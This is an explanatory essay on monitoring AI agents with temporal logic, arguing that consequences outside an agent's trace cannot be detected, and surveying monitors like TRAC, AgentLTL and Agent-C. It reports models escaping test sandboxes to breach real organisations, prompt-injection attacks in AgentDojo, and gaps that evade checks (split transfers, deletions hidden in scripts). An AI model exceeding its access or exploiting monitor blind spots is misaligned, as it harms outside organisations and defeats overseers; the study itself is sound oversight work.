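# Forbidden consequences that an AI agent never observes

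## What an agent observes and what its actions bring about

An AI agent is a language model that can act. Software around the model gives it a task, then carries out the commands it writes and returns the results until the model finishes the task or the session closes. Companies use agents to write code, deal with customers and maintain computer systems. They also want agents to follow rules, and the usual way to check that they do is to compare the record of each session with the rules.

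Some effects of an agent's actions never enter that record. A deletion can cause damage weeks after the session, on a machine the agent never opened, at a company whose logs no outsider can read. There is already a reported case of agents harming outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform (Fortune, 2026). Forbidding, foreseeing or tracing a consequence that the agent never observes is a problem for computer science, and in part for philosophy and law.

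### The loop and its record

An agent works in a loop: it observes, chooses an action, and observes what comes back. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, a study of how agents recover from their own mistakes, give the loop a compact notation. Let o₀ be the first observation, aₜ the action at step t, oₜ the observation that follows it, and rₜ whatever reasoning the agent writes down before acting. After t steps the record is

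τₜ = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

The agent draws its next action from its policy π, a probability distribution that depends on the task g and this record τₜ: aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | g, τₜ). The observations are screenshots, page content or tool responses, depending on the agent. Everything an agent receives during a run, including instructions, makes up its observation stream. The trace is the recorded sequence of observations and actions, also called a transcript or trajectory.

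That formula does not include the state of the world. *Represented but Not Used* (2026), a paper on decision-making in language-model agents, uses the standard mathematical term for this situation, a partially observable Markov decision process. Actions change the state of the world, but the agent never observes that state directly, so it has to choose based on its observation history.

An agent's trace can differ from what happened in the world. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, separates the transcript of a test from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

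How often an agent's observations differ from what its actions bring about depends on what one uses the trace to check. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) call the messages that tools return "receipts". In one of their two test environments, the agent fills in a plan with values that it has to look up. Agents declared 1,074 of 1,350 such runs finished, and in 393 of those the plan held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as set. In the other environment, all 72 successful changes to a database had really taken effect. The receipts in the first environment were also accurate, since the tool had set the value, but a receipt confirms little beyond the operation itself.

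### The deleted folder

In an invented case, a company tells its maintenance agent to free disk space. The agent finds an old shared folder and deletes it, the tool returns "deleted, 40 GB freed", and the session closes. Nineteen days later, a partner firm's monthly payment job fails because it needs a file that was in the folder. A thousand payments go out late, and only the partner's logs show the failure.

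The receipt is true, and the trace is a complete record of the session. The trace doesn't include the rest of the world run, which is the full course of events that the session was a small part of. The world run also includes more than what Anthropic calls the outcome, because the outcome is the state of the environment when the test ends, and every payment was still in order on the day of the deletion.

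*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking programs while they run, gives a simple notation for the relation between what happens in the world and what an observer sees. It uses a set of basic statements, called propositions, each of which is true or false at any moment. A world run is a sequence of sets, each containing the propositions true at that step. An observer can see only some of the propositions, so at each step it gets only the visible part of the set. In symbols, obs(σ) = σ ∩ AP_obs, where σ is the set of propositions true at the step and AP_obs is the set of propositions visible to the observer.

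Three propositions are enough to describe the deleted folder example: *delete* (the agent deletes a folder), *receipt* (the tool confirms the deletion) and *h* (payments are late because of a deletion). The agent can observe only the first two.

| | Day 1, deletion | Day 1, confirmation | Days between | Day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World run | {delete} | {receipt} | ∅ | {h} |
| The agent's share of it | {delete} | {receipt} | ∅ | ∅ |

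Even the second row overstates what the agent observes. In Bollig's basic model, every observer receives something at every step, even if only an empty set, so it can at least count the steps. A closed session receives nothing, so its trace stops after the second entry.

### Two rules and the labels they need

A specification is a precise statement of which runs a rule permits. Since most rules for agents concern order and time, authors often write them in temporal logic, which adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". G means "always", F "eventually" and P "once in the past"; a further operator, U, means "until". Two short formulas matter for the deleted folder:

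- G ¬h, "always not h": at no step are payments late because of a deletion.
- G (delete → P approved), "every deletion was approved earlier": whenever the agent deletes a folder, somebody has approved it at that step or before.

The first formula forbids a consequence, and it covers the whole future. The second is about the agent's own action and what preceded it, so by the moment of a deletion everything that bears on that deletion has already happened. (As it stands the second formula is too generous. A single approval, of anything, would cover all later deletions, and a working version would need a separate proposition for each folder.)

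A monitor is a program that reads a trace and returns a verdict on a specification. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) built monitors for language-model agents, intended for business rules such as "Do not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorization". Their monitors return one of three verdicts: satisfied, violated, or neither yet. If an agent deletes something without prior approval, the monitor immediately returns "violated". For G ¬h, the verdict when the maintenance session closes is "neither yet", because late payments can still occur after a period without any.

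A labelling function connects the symbols in a formula to the command lines, messages and screenshots in a trace. It takes the trace up to a given step and returns the set of propositions that are true there. A few lines of code can label *delete* by looking for the deletion command. *Approved* is harder to label, because if a manager wrote "clear out the old stuff" on Monday, it may be unclear whether that covered a particular folder. Alamdari and colleagues use a language model to answer such questions and use the logic to reason about order and time. They prove that a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" is then final, meaning that nothing later in the run could overturn it, but the proof assumes that the labels include every relevant proposition and that none is wrongly assigned.

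That assumption fails for *h*, because nothing at any step of the maintenance session shows whether *h* is true. A labelling function will presumably return "not h" by default, so the monitor will not report a violation. A better labelling function would not help, since a run that ends in late payments and one that does not can leave the same trace.

Alamdari and colleagues did not face this difficulty because they tested their monitors in simulated worlds of package delivery, cooking and school science, and could take the perfect labels directly from the state of the simulation. The company with the maintenance agent has no such access to its partner's payment system.

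### Three ways out of the trace

The late payments do not appear in the trace because they happen after the session has closed, in a system where the agent does not look, and only another organisation records them. Any one of these reasons would be enough.

Delay alone can keep an agent from observing a consequence. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, while setting up a software project, changes the version of the Python programming language for the whole machine. The project now runs, and the step looks like a harmless upgrade. Later the package managers and services that relied on the old version break, and repair may mean reinstalling the system. The damage occurs on the machine where the agent was working, and the owner's logs can show it, but it happens too late for the agent to observe.

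*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives an example, also invented, of a consequence that an agent misses only because of where it happens. A user asks an agent to email a slide deck to a group within the company, and it does. The group includes an outside address, so the deck leaks as the message goes out, while the session is still open. The company's own membership list would reveal the leak, but the agent had no occasion to open it.

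The third condition is harder to isolate, because a harm that only outsiders record usually also happens out of the agent's sight. But a support agent might open a customer's file on a partner firm's portal when the customer had withdrawn consent that morning and only the partner's consent register showed it. The breach would then happen during the session, on the page the agent is viewing, and that page would look the same as it did the day before.

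The distinction between the three matters because they call for different remedies, and no single remedy would have shown the agent the failed payment caused by the deleted folder. If the agent had stayed in session for three more weeks, it would still have been watching only its own company's disk. A search of every system at both firms on the day of the deletion would have found no failed payment, because none had failed yet. Access to the partner's logs would not have helped either, because the agent's session closed nineteen days before the entry appeared.

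Setia and colleagues also measured how much a reader of the trace misses. They gave one copy of a language model the trace of an agent's run and another copy read-only access to the environment the agent had changed, then asked both whether harm had occurred. Both returned a verdict on 127 real harms. Both copies caught 66 of these, only the copy that inspected the environment caught another 33, only the copy that read the trace caught another 10, and neither caught the remaining 18.

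The 33 runs do not all involve harms absent from the trace. In one, the agent wrote a decoy payment card over the user's real one. The trace contains the write, which looks like any other, and a sharper reader might have caught it. The study also overstates how well inspection works, because its harms lie inside a test environment that the experimenters can open, and nearly all of them were already present at inspection. One exception was a keylogger, a program that secretly records keystrokes, whose effect had not yet appeared when the model inspected the environment. Setia and colleagues say that no inspection at a finite time can decide such a case.

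The inspecting model also had trouble with deletions. In one run, it could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, but the trace contained the deletion command. In the invented example, the evidence is similarly split between two companies. The maintenance agent's trace records the deletion and the partner's logs record the missing file, but neither company has both records.

### Harms that nobody read and harms that no rule forbade

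Two other failures look much the same from outside, since in each of them harm occurs and no alarm sounds.

Sometimes the trace records the harm and nobody notices. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by Anthropic on 30 July 2026, describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a security test and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own stored transcripts. According to Fortune, the company went through 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and the earliest incident dated back to April, so Anthropic had held evidence of it since then.

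Reading an agent's traces does not always reveal the harm. In two of the three test environments that Setia and colleagues used, the model that read the traces missed 31 harms, and for 27 of them its stated reason was that the action was authorised, instructed or routine. In such cases the trace can still contain the evidence, and a better reader might find it.

In other cases the harm is visible but the rule does not cover it. Setia and colleagues describe a fixed check that searches one location for a stolen file and passes the run if the agent writes the same file under a different name. Similarly, an agent that makes two transfers of $6,000 each without authorisation complies with the $10,000 rule, even though the trace shows both transfers in full. Whoever wrote the rule can fix it once someone points out the gap.

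Neither repair solves the problem of the deleted folder, because an auditor could have read the maintenance agent's full trace on the evening of the deletion, and G ¬h already forbids what went wrong.

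## Why no monitor can separate runs that look the same

An auditor who read the maintenance agent's whole trace on the evening of the deletion could not have found the violation. This follows from a short argument about functions that applies to any monitor, whether it is a simple script, a language model or a person.

### The same trace, the same verdict

Take two world runs that begin with the same deletion and the same receipt. The run w is the one already described, with late payments on day 20. In the run w′, nobody needs anything in the folder and no payment is ever late. As sequences of true propositions they are

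w = {delete} {receipt} ∅ … ∅ {h} ∅ …

w′ = {delete} {receipt} ∅ … ∅ ∅ ∅ …

The observation function obs removes *h* and leaves the same sequence in both cases, so obs(w) = obs(w′). Bollig calls two such runs indistinguishable to the observer.

A monitor M takes a sequence of observations and returns a verdict. Because obs(w) = obs(w′), M returns the same verdict for both runs. If that verdict is an alarm, it is a false alarm on w′. Otherwise, M has missed the harm in w.

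Randomizing the monitor's alarms doesn't help. Suppose M raises an alarm on this trace with probability p. It then misses the harm in w with probability 1 − p and raises a false alarm on w′ with probability p. These two error rates add up to 1 for any p, so M does no better than a coin toss that ignores the trace.

The proof holds however M works, so using a larger model or a more careful reader doesn't help. It does require that both runs be possible and that their traces match exactly. A critic could reasonably challenge the second condition, because real folders contain clues. A folder called "payments_export", or one that somebody opened last week, looks different from a folder of old holiday photos, and a monitor that uses such clues will do better than chance. But those clues make the traces differ, and the proof still applies to every pair of runs whose traces match. One such pair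 is enough to rule out a monitor that is always right, though the company may not care if the pair is rare enough.

The same limit applies to the agent's own choices. Its policy π(· | g, τₜ) depends only on its task g and its record so far. Whether the partner's job reads the folder is settled before the deletion, but the record up to then is the same in w and w′. The agent therefore deletes the folder with the same probability q in the harmless world and the harmful one. An instruction such as "delete it only if nobody needs it" changes g in the same way in both worlds, so the two probabilities remain equal. If the agent never deletes the folder in the harmful world, it never deletes it in the harmless one either.

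Unlike a monitor that only reads, the agent can change what it observes, for example by writing to the partner to ask. If the partner's staff know about the payment job, their reply will differ between the two worlds, and so will the records from then on. The agent has to ask before the deletion.

### Undecided for now and undecided for good

Monitors with three verdicts do not avoid the dilemma. They can return "undecided" on both runs, which avoids an unjustified "satisfied" but still raises no alarm on w.

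*Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) defines three verdicts for a monitor that sees every event. The verdict is "satisfied" if all possible continuations of the trace satisfy the specification, "violated" if all of them violate it, and "undecided" otherwise. Bollig extends this definition to an observer with a partial view. Such a monitor must consider every world run that fits the observations, including runs with different pasts. It may return a definite verdict only if all these runs satisfy the specification or all of them violate it.

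A specification is monitorable if, after any finite sequence of observations, some continuation would lead to a definite verdict. For an observer who can see *h*, G ¬h is monitorable because one more step with *h* in it would give the verdict "violated". The monitor will never return "satisfied", because a late payment could always come tomorrow. "The backup runs again and again, forever" is not monitorable even for an observer who sees everything, since any finite record could continue in a way that satisfies the specification or in a way that violates it.

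With *h* hidden and nothing known about which runs are possible, G ¬h stops being monitorable too. Every sequence of observations, however long, fits both a run in which payments were late at the first step and a run in which they are never late. In the literature, a trace prefix is called ugly if no continuation of it can lead to a definite verdict, so every prefix here is ugly. G ¬h also fails the weaker kind of monitorability that Ferrando and Cardoso describe, which requires only that some trace can lead to a verdict.

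In practice the failure is easy to overlook. With "not h" as the default label, the monitor handles *h* as an observable event that has not occurred yet, and returns "undecided". A properly connected monitor would return the same result if *h* had not occurred, so the output doesn't show whether the rule is being monitored at all.

Ferrando and Cardoso want monitors to detect when they can no longer reach a verdict, so that they can stop and free their memory. Their example is a rover inspecting a nuclear facility, where computing power is scarce. Their monitor checks whether its state machine can still reach a state with a definite verdict. That check would not help here, because the state machine for G ¬h always has a transition to "violated" on the input *h*, even if that input can never arrive.

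### When the session ends and when a deadline passes

The definitions so far assume that runs go on forever, but an agent's trace is finite. Some temporal logics are made for finite traces. They treat the last entry as the end of the run, so "always" means "at every step up to the last". On a trace of *n* steps, G ¬*h* is true exactly when *h* is false at steps 1 to *n*.

No payment is late at either of the maintenance trace's two steps, so the formula is true and the verdict is "satisfied". Better labels would not change the verdict, because no payment had failed yet when the session closed. Finite-trace logic evaluates the formula only over the steps in the trace, so harm that occurs after the session ends cannot make it false.

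This way of reading "always" suits a rule about the session itself, such as a requirement that every deletion have prior approval. For a rule about consequences, it turns "nothing has happened yet" into "nothing will happen". The rule's author has to decide which of the two they mean, and the formula G ¬h is the same for both.

As a compromise, the company could set a deadline and require that the deletion cause no late payments within 30 days. An observer who sees *h* can always decide this rule. It returns "violated" on day 20 if payments are late then, and "satisfied" once day 30 has ended without a failure. The length of the window matters because a monthly job can have 31 days between runs. If the agent deletes the folder just after one run, the next run fails outside the window, and the monitor correctly reports that the company kept its rule.

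To return "satisfied", the monitor needs a signal that day 30 has ended, and a closed session sends none. Bollig illustrates the problem with a system that either produces an error before time 1 or stays silent until time 100. Silence up to time 1 is enough to establish that no error has occurred, but a monitor that changes state only when it reads a new event cannot report this until time 100. It needs a timeout or a clock that produces its own event.

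The monitor also needs news of the payments. If the partner reports only failures, silence on day 30 can mean that all went well or that nobody reported a failure. A daily message of "all payments on time" would be better, because a missing message would then be a sign of a failure. In one of Bollig's example systems, the observer sees the same signal at every step except the one where the error happens, so the gap reveals the error. In a real network, outages also produce gaps, and each would set off a false alarm unless the company could tell that an outage had caused it.

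### Whether a harm comes to light in time

Even if a monitor cannot detect a harm when it happens, later observations may reveal it. Engineers call a system diagnosable if every hidden fault becomes known within a fixed delay. Sampath and co-authors introduced the concept in 1995 for systems that one can describe as sequences of events. Bollig writes it in temporal logic:

G (e → Xᴰ K P e)

Here *e* is the hidden fault, Xᴰ means "D steps later", and K means "the observer knows". The observer knows a statement if it is true in every possible run that fits the observations. The formula means that whenever a fault occurs, the observer knows D steps later that it has occurred.

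Bollig proves that a system fails this test exactly when it has two runs that look the same to the observer up to step k + D, where one has a fault at step k and the other has no fault up to step k + D. This is the pair w and w′ again, with a deadline added. Requiring detection within a fixed delay is stricter than requiring it eventually. If the partner will always complain but may take any length of time, the company will eventually learn of every failure but can't name a day by which it will know.

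Opacity is the opposite property. It requires that the observer never know that a secret event *s* has occurred, written G ¬K P s. Security researchers use it to define secrecy. Some systems are neither diagnosable nor opaque, because one fault that stays hidden is enough to make a system undiagnosable, but opacity requires every occurrence of the secret event to stay hidden.

Whether the deleted folder is diagnosable depends on which runs are possible and on who sees what. Four runs are enough to work it out:

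| Run | What happens | Agent's trace | Partner's log | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent deletes the folder; the payment job needs a file in it | deletion, receipt | file missing on day 20 | yes |
| B | The agent deletes the folder; nobody needs it | deletion, receipt | nothing | no |
| C | The agent deletes nothing; the partner's own staff remove the file | nothing | file missing on day 20 | no |
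| D | The partner's staff remove the file; a week later the agent deletes the folder | deletion, receipt | file missing on day 20 | no |

With the agent's trace alone, A and B look the same however long the monitor waits, so the system is not diagnosable for any delay. It is also opaque, because A is the only run in which the deletion causes late payments, and B always produces the same trace. The partner may prefer this confidentiality, since few firms want outsiders to know when their payments fail, but it also keeps the company from learning what its agent did.

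The partner's log is not enough by itself either, because A and C look the same in it. A missing file is just as likely to make the partner's engineers suspect their own colleagues. Bollig also describes a setup where several observers each monitor their own data, and the system raises an alarm as soon as one of them is certain. Here, neither observer would ever be certain.

If somebody compares the two records, A, B and C all look different. Leaving D aside for now, the harm is then diagnosable, with a delay equal to the time the partner takes to hand over its log. Bollig proves that, for a single observer, being able to detect every fault within a given number of steps is equivalent to being able to confirm, that many steps late, that there was no fault. So if log entries arrive within five days, the company can say on day 35 whether it kept its 30-day rule.

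In run D, the agent deleted the folder and the file was missing on day 20, but the file had gone before the agent arrived. The combined records are the same as in run A, so the harm is again not diagnosable. They show only that a deletion and a failure both occurred, while *h* also requires that the deletion caused the failure. A listing of the folder's contents from just before the deletion would separate the two runs.

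The main obstacle is writing a model of the system, rather than computing power. Given a finite model, an algorithm can check diagnosability in time polynomial in the size of the model and the delay. Opacity is harder to check, and no algorithm can decide it in general once the model includes exact times. To write the model, a company would need to know every program that reads its shared folders, and if it could list them all, it would have little need for the algorithm.

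### Verdicts that rest on an assumption

Without that complete list, the company can still make an assumption about who reads the folder, and a monitor can use that assumption to reach verdicts on events it never sees. Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) give the procedure in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*. The monitor starts from all runs that fit its observations and removes those that the assumption excludes. It returns "satisfied" if every remaining run satisfies the specification, "violated" if every one violates it, and "unknown" if some satisfy it and others violate it. If no run remains, the observations contradict the assumption, and the monitor returns "out-of-model".

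Suppose the company assumes that the partner's payment job reads a file in the folder every month and that no other copy exists. These assumptions rule out run B. If the company also assumes that the partner's staff leave the file alone, that rules out run D, and only run A still fits the agent's trace. The monitor can then return "violated" on day 1, nineteen days before any payment is late. The harm is also diagnosable from the trace and a calendar, because the job must have run and failed within 31 days of the deletion.

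Suppose instead that the company assumes nobody outside reads the folder. That assumption excludes A, so the monitor returns "satisfied" for this deletion, also on day 1. The trace is the same in both cases, so the difference in verdict comes entirely from the assumption.

Cimatti and colleagues simulated a conveyor belt that carries items between processing machines. A working machine takes 8 to 10 time units per item. A permanent fault, which the monitor cannot observe, shortens this to 7 to 9. A machine that stops after 7.5 units must be faulty, but one that stops after 8.5 could be either working or faulty. They also gave the monitor an interval two units wide in place of each exact timestamp.

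Several imprecise times can still show together whether a fault occurred. In one example, the machine starts at time 1 and first stops somewhere between times 8 and 10, which doesn't show whether there is a fault. A sound machine would then stop for the second time between 19 and 22, but the monitor observes that stop between 16 and 18, so there must have been a fault. In 1,000 simulated runs with a faulty belt, the monitor found the fault after two observations in 93 runs, and the slowest run took 77 observations.

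Assumptions can also let a monitor reach a verdict earlier. In another of their experiments, ten events had to follow one another within a time limit, and each gap between events lasted 50 to 100 time units. A monitor that used this information reached a verdict before the last event in 522 of 1,000 runs, compared with 33 runs for a monitor that did not use it.

The general approach is older. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta used a model of the monitored system as the assumption in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, and noted in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* that assumptions can make an unmonitorable specification monitorable. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022) also found that declared assumptions sharpen verdicts when inputs are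 imprecise or missing. They tried their method on car-emissions tests and heart-rate monitoring.

These successes only partly carry over to the maintenance agent. A fault in the conveyor belt changes the timing of stops, which the monitor observes, so a rough model and enough data will usually expose it. But the agent's trace is the same whether or not a partner reads the folder, no matter how long the trace is. An assumption can help there only if it links the deletion directly to the late payments, and to make that assumption, somebody must already know about the payment job or guess that it exists.

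The assumption may be wrong, and the "out-of-model" verdict guards against this only when an observation contradicts the assumption. In the invented case, the company wrongly believes that nobody outside reads the folder. A deletion followed by a receipt is consistent with that belief, so the monitor returns "satisfied", and that verdict stands if nothing more arrives. If the partner's log arrives and shows that a job looked for the file, the verdict changes to "out-of-model". The company needed the assumption because it didn't have the log, but it can learn that the assumption was false only from the log.

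Cimatti and colleagues also prove that a stricter assumption never makes a verdict less specific. This helps when the assumption is true, but a company that rules out too much can also get more definite verdicts, with no sign that they are wrong. The conveyor-belt trials do not show how often this would happen, because the experimenters generated all observations from the assumption itself.

Much therefore depends on where an assumption comes from. Cimatti and colleagues suggest taking assumptions from design documents or from data on the system in operation. The builder of a conveyor belt knows how long each step should take, but shared folders tend to acquire users nobody planned for. Data can also mislead, because an access log that covers only the last two weeks will usually miss someone who reads the folder once a month. Instead of making a flat assumption, the company could assign a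 probability that such a reader exists, or it could forbid deleting shared folders altogether.

### The diamond and the camera

The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge describes a well-known thought experiment with a similar pair of runs. An AI system operates the doors and machinery of a vault that holds a diamond, and the owner watches through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The owner would see a diamond either way, so by the argument above, no monitor that uses only the video can tell the two cases apart.

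The forum post *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the general problem, in which developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions interfere with the cameras. The model may have to represent this interference internally to predict the footage correctly, even though the footage doesn't show it. Training a model to report such facts is an open problem.

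The vault differs from the folder in what the AI system's internal state, m, can reveal. In the vault, the owner's observations are the same in both runs, but m may differ because the system may have predicted the theft. Reading m could then separate the runs, much as the partner's log separates A from B. In the folder case, the agent computes m from its inputs, which are the same in w and w′, so m is also the same apart from chance variation. Even a perfectly honest agent, or a perfect method for reading m, would therefore give the same answer in both worlds. At best, that answer would be that the agent did not know whether anyone used the folder, which would still have been useful to hear before the deletion.

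Reading m is hard even when the information is there. The centre's report considers training a "reporter", a component that answers questions about the vault from the model's internal state. People can reward it only for answers they can check. One possible reporter describes what is in the vault, and another describes what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers in every case that people can check correctly, so the developers cannot tell from the training data which one they have trained.

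Suppose that the agent in the invented case, while looking for large files, had opened a configuration file that named the partner's payment job and the folder that job reads, and that the company's monitor received only commands and receipts. Only the agent's inputs would then differ between the harmful and the harmless world, which would make the case more like the vault. The company could give its monitor the missing information by sharing the full trace or by getting the agent to report what it had found.

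## Rules that forbid an action because of what it may lead to

The company in the invented case cannot monitor late payments, but it can monitor deletions. It could therefore replace G ¬h with a rule about deletion, either a total ban, G ¬delete, or the milder approval rule, G (delete → P approved). Both are proxy rules, which forbid or restrict an observable action because of a consequence that the monitor cannot observe. The rule against unauthorised transactions above $10,000 is also a proxy rule, because it exists to prevent mistakes and fraud, not because large transfers are objectionable in themselves.

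### When a proxy rule is sound

A proxy rule is sound if the harm does not occur in any possible run of the world that obeys the rule. A ban is sound only if every causal path from the agent to the harm includes an action that the monitor recognises and can stop.

G ¬delete seems to pass this test only because *h* is limited to payments that are late because of a deletion. The partner's job also fails if the agent renames the folder, moves it to another disk or withdraws the partner's permission to read it. If the company counts those failures as harm too, as it surely should, the agent can still cause harm without breaking the ban on deletion. The monitor may also miss a deletion if the agent puts the command in a script and the trace shows only that the script ran.

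In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) sets out what a monitor needs in order to block operations reliably. Let *u* be the sequence of operations completed so far, *x* the operation that the agent now requests, and *L* the set of sequences that the rule allows. Ferrando proves that the completed operations always stay within *L* if four conditions hold:

- Every operation passes through a checkpoint that can hold it back.
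- The checkpoint handles operations one at a time, so *u* is always up to date.
- The monitor rejects *x* whenever adding it to *u* would give a sequence outside *L*.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really stops the operation.

The proof is by induction. The empty sequence is in *L*, a rejected operation leaves *u* unchanged, and an accepted one produces another sequence in *L*. The proof covers only operations that go through the checkpoint, such as tool calls. The claim that keeping these operations within *L* also keeps the partner's payments on time is a claim about the world and needs a separate argument.

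With an approval rule, that claim depends on what the approver knows. G (delete → P approved) is sound only if the approver refuses whenever somebody needs the folder. A manager who has never heard of the partner's payment job will probably approve the deletion, and the payments will then fail even though the agent followed the rule.

A total ban on deletions doesn't require anyone to know which ones will cause harm, but it is expensive because harmful and harmless deletions look the same beforehand, so the ban must block both. Suppose one deletion in 500 causes $50,000 of damage, making the average damage $100 per deletion. Blocking all deletions then makes sense only if the average deletion is worth less than $100 to the company. In general, a ban is worthwhile if *pH* > *B*, where *p* is the chance of harm, *H* its size and *B* the benefit of the action.

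Poor design can make that drawback worse. Ferrando describes a monitor that checks whether the agent has ever *requested* an unapproved action. One request puts the monitor in permanent violation, even if a checkpoint stops the action. If the company's policy is to block on every violation, the monitor will then reject approved requests too. Clearing its memory after each rejection would end the lockout but also erase approvals, and withdrawals of approval, that still matter. A better checkpoint keeps the history and checks only whether the current request is allowed.

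### What current monitors read

TRAC, the monitor that Alamdari and colleagues built, reads the agent's inputs and outputs. After each step, it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy. For example, the rule (¬delete) U approved means "no deletion until somebody approves". If an approval comes first, nothing remains to satisfy, and the verdict is "satisfied". If a deletion comes first, the formula becomes false, and the verdict is "violated". The formula G ¬h stays the same after every step labelled "not h".

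This bookkeeping is useful because language models are poor at it. When Alamdari and colleagues asked models to judge whether one event eventually followed another, the smaller models became less accurate once the events were about ten steps apart. Frontier models stayed accurate on that rule but showed the same decline on a more complex one.

An extended version of TRAC also predicts violations. It samples *m* possible continuations from the agent's own model, each three outputs long in the experiments, and checks each one against the formula. The estimated risk is the share of continuations that break the rule:

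risk ≈ (number of sampled continuations that violate the formula) / *m*.

If the risk is too high, TRAC can draw five new outputs and keep the one with the fewest predicted violations, add a reminder of the rule to the prompt, or switch to a copy of the model instructed only to obey the rules. In every combination of model and test environment, at least one of these measures reduced violations.

However, the prediction covers only the trace. The company could use it to learn that its agent is about to delete a folder without approval, but not that payments will be late, because the samples contain only what the model might write next, with no new outside input after the first step. Sampling thirty steps ahead instead of three would not add the partner's payment job to the samples.

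*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks a narrower record, which contains each step's tool name, arguments, result and position in the run. Before a tool call runs, AgentLTL adds it to the record and blocks it if it would definitely break a rule. A rule that something must *eventually* happen can't be broken while the run continues, so AgentLTL checks it when the run ends. It then scores the run from 0 to 1 by the share of rules the agent obeyed, weighted by importance.

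A monitor's response to a violation can also affect how well the agent performs. In one setting, AgentLTL blocked an offending call and gave a warning, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it unchanged. In a stricter setting, it ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. One of the seven models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged 0.596 without enforcement, 0.867 with warnings and 0.530 in the stricter setting, which left it no chance to recover. These were artificial arithmetic tasks, where a repeated call does no damage, but blocking only the first attempt would do little to prevent a deletion.

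*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system designed to read an agent's tool calls and their results, and also to query the current state of the tools. One of the paper's rules allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card, so Agent-C checks the order database to find the original method. Before each call, a program called a solver checks whether the run could still satisfy all the rules if the call went ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

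In principle, such a query could distinguish the harmful deletion from the harmless one. If the storage system could list every program that reads a folder, a rule could forbid deleting any folder that a program reads. But somebody has to write the query, and the partner's schedule is not in the company's storage system. Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the state of the tools, which is unlikely for a folder that two firms share. Its rules also can't refer to the result of a later event. A rule can require the agent to call a certain tool after a deletion, but it can't require that the payment job then succeed.

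### What "100% conformance, 0% harm" measures

Kamath and colleagues report that Agent-C achieved "100% conformance, 0% harm". They tested it on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service conversations. They also tested it on 34 tasks of their own, 17 retail and 17 airline, in which a user tries to get the agent to break the rules.

Conformance is the share of runs in which the agent obeyed the specified policies. Agent-C is designed to guarantee a score of 100% by blocking any call that would break the policies its developers have encoded, so that score mainly confirms that the program works as intended.

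A run counts as harmful only if the agent both broke the policy and completed a sequence of calls that the researchers had listed as malicious for that task. A run that conforms to the policy therefore can't be harmful, so the 0% harm rate follows from the 100% conformance rate. The comparison with unguarded agents is more informative. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the malicious sequence in 29.4% of the adversarial retail runs, equivalent to 5 of the 17 tasks. The same model completed 80.5% of the ordinary retail tasks with Agent-C, compared with 76.5% without it.

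Neither measure covers what happens after the session. If the maintenance agent had obtained approval before deleting the folder, this method would have scored the agent's run as conforming and harmless.

### Replaying recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined whether general proxy rules catch real attacks and how many harmless runs they flag. They used recorded runs from existing security tests rather than running any agents, and fed these to MonPoly, an established monitor for a temporal logic that can also refer to particular objects and lengths of time.

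Five rules each required approval before a certain type of risky action. The five types were destroying something, disabling a protection, committing money, sending data outside, and operating a device or changing its configuration. Tools were assigned to these types using a list of keywords, so a tool with "delete" in its name counted as destructive.

The first set of runs came from AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in an email or web page can divert an agent from its task. Kekatos and colleagues used 6,680 runs in which GPT-4o was attacked, and the attack succeeded in 1,931 of them. Their rules flagged 1,354 of the successful attacks (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of the 123 runs that contained no attack (29.3%). This second rate is uncertain because there were so few such runs, and its 95% interval is 22.0% to 37.8%.

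The results varied widely between AgentDojo's four settings:

| Setting | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| All four | 70.1% | 29.3% |

Banking has the highest figures in both columns because attackers and legitimate customers both want the agent to send money. A monitor that stopped 19 of 24 ordinary banking runs would be unusable as an automatic block. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the general rules only to select runs for human review.

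The second set was STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful last step. The rules flagged that last step in 347 chains, or 71.8%. The other 136 chains ended in an action that belonged to none of the five types, such as changing a calendar entry. Three other monitoring programs returned the same 347, so the result is unlikely to be due to a programming error.

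A third collection, R-Judge, includes many cases where the harm lies in what the agent writes, such as unsafe advice. The rules flagged only 71 of its 301 unsafe records and also flagged 44 of its 270 safe ones.

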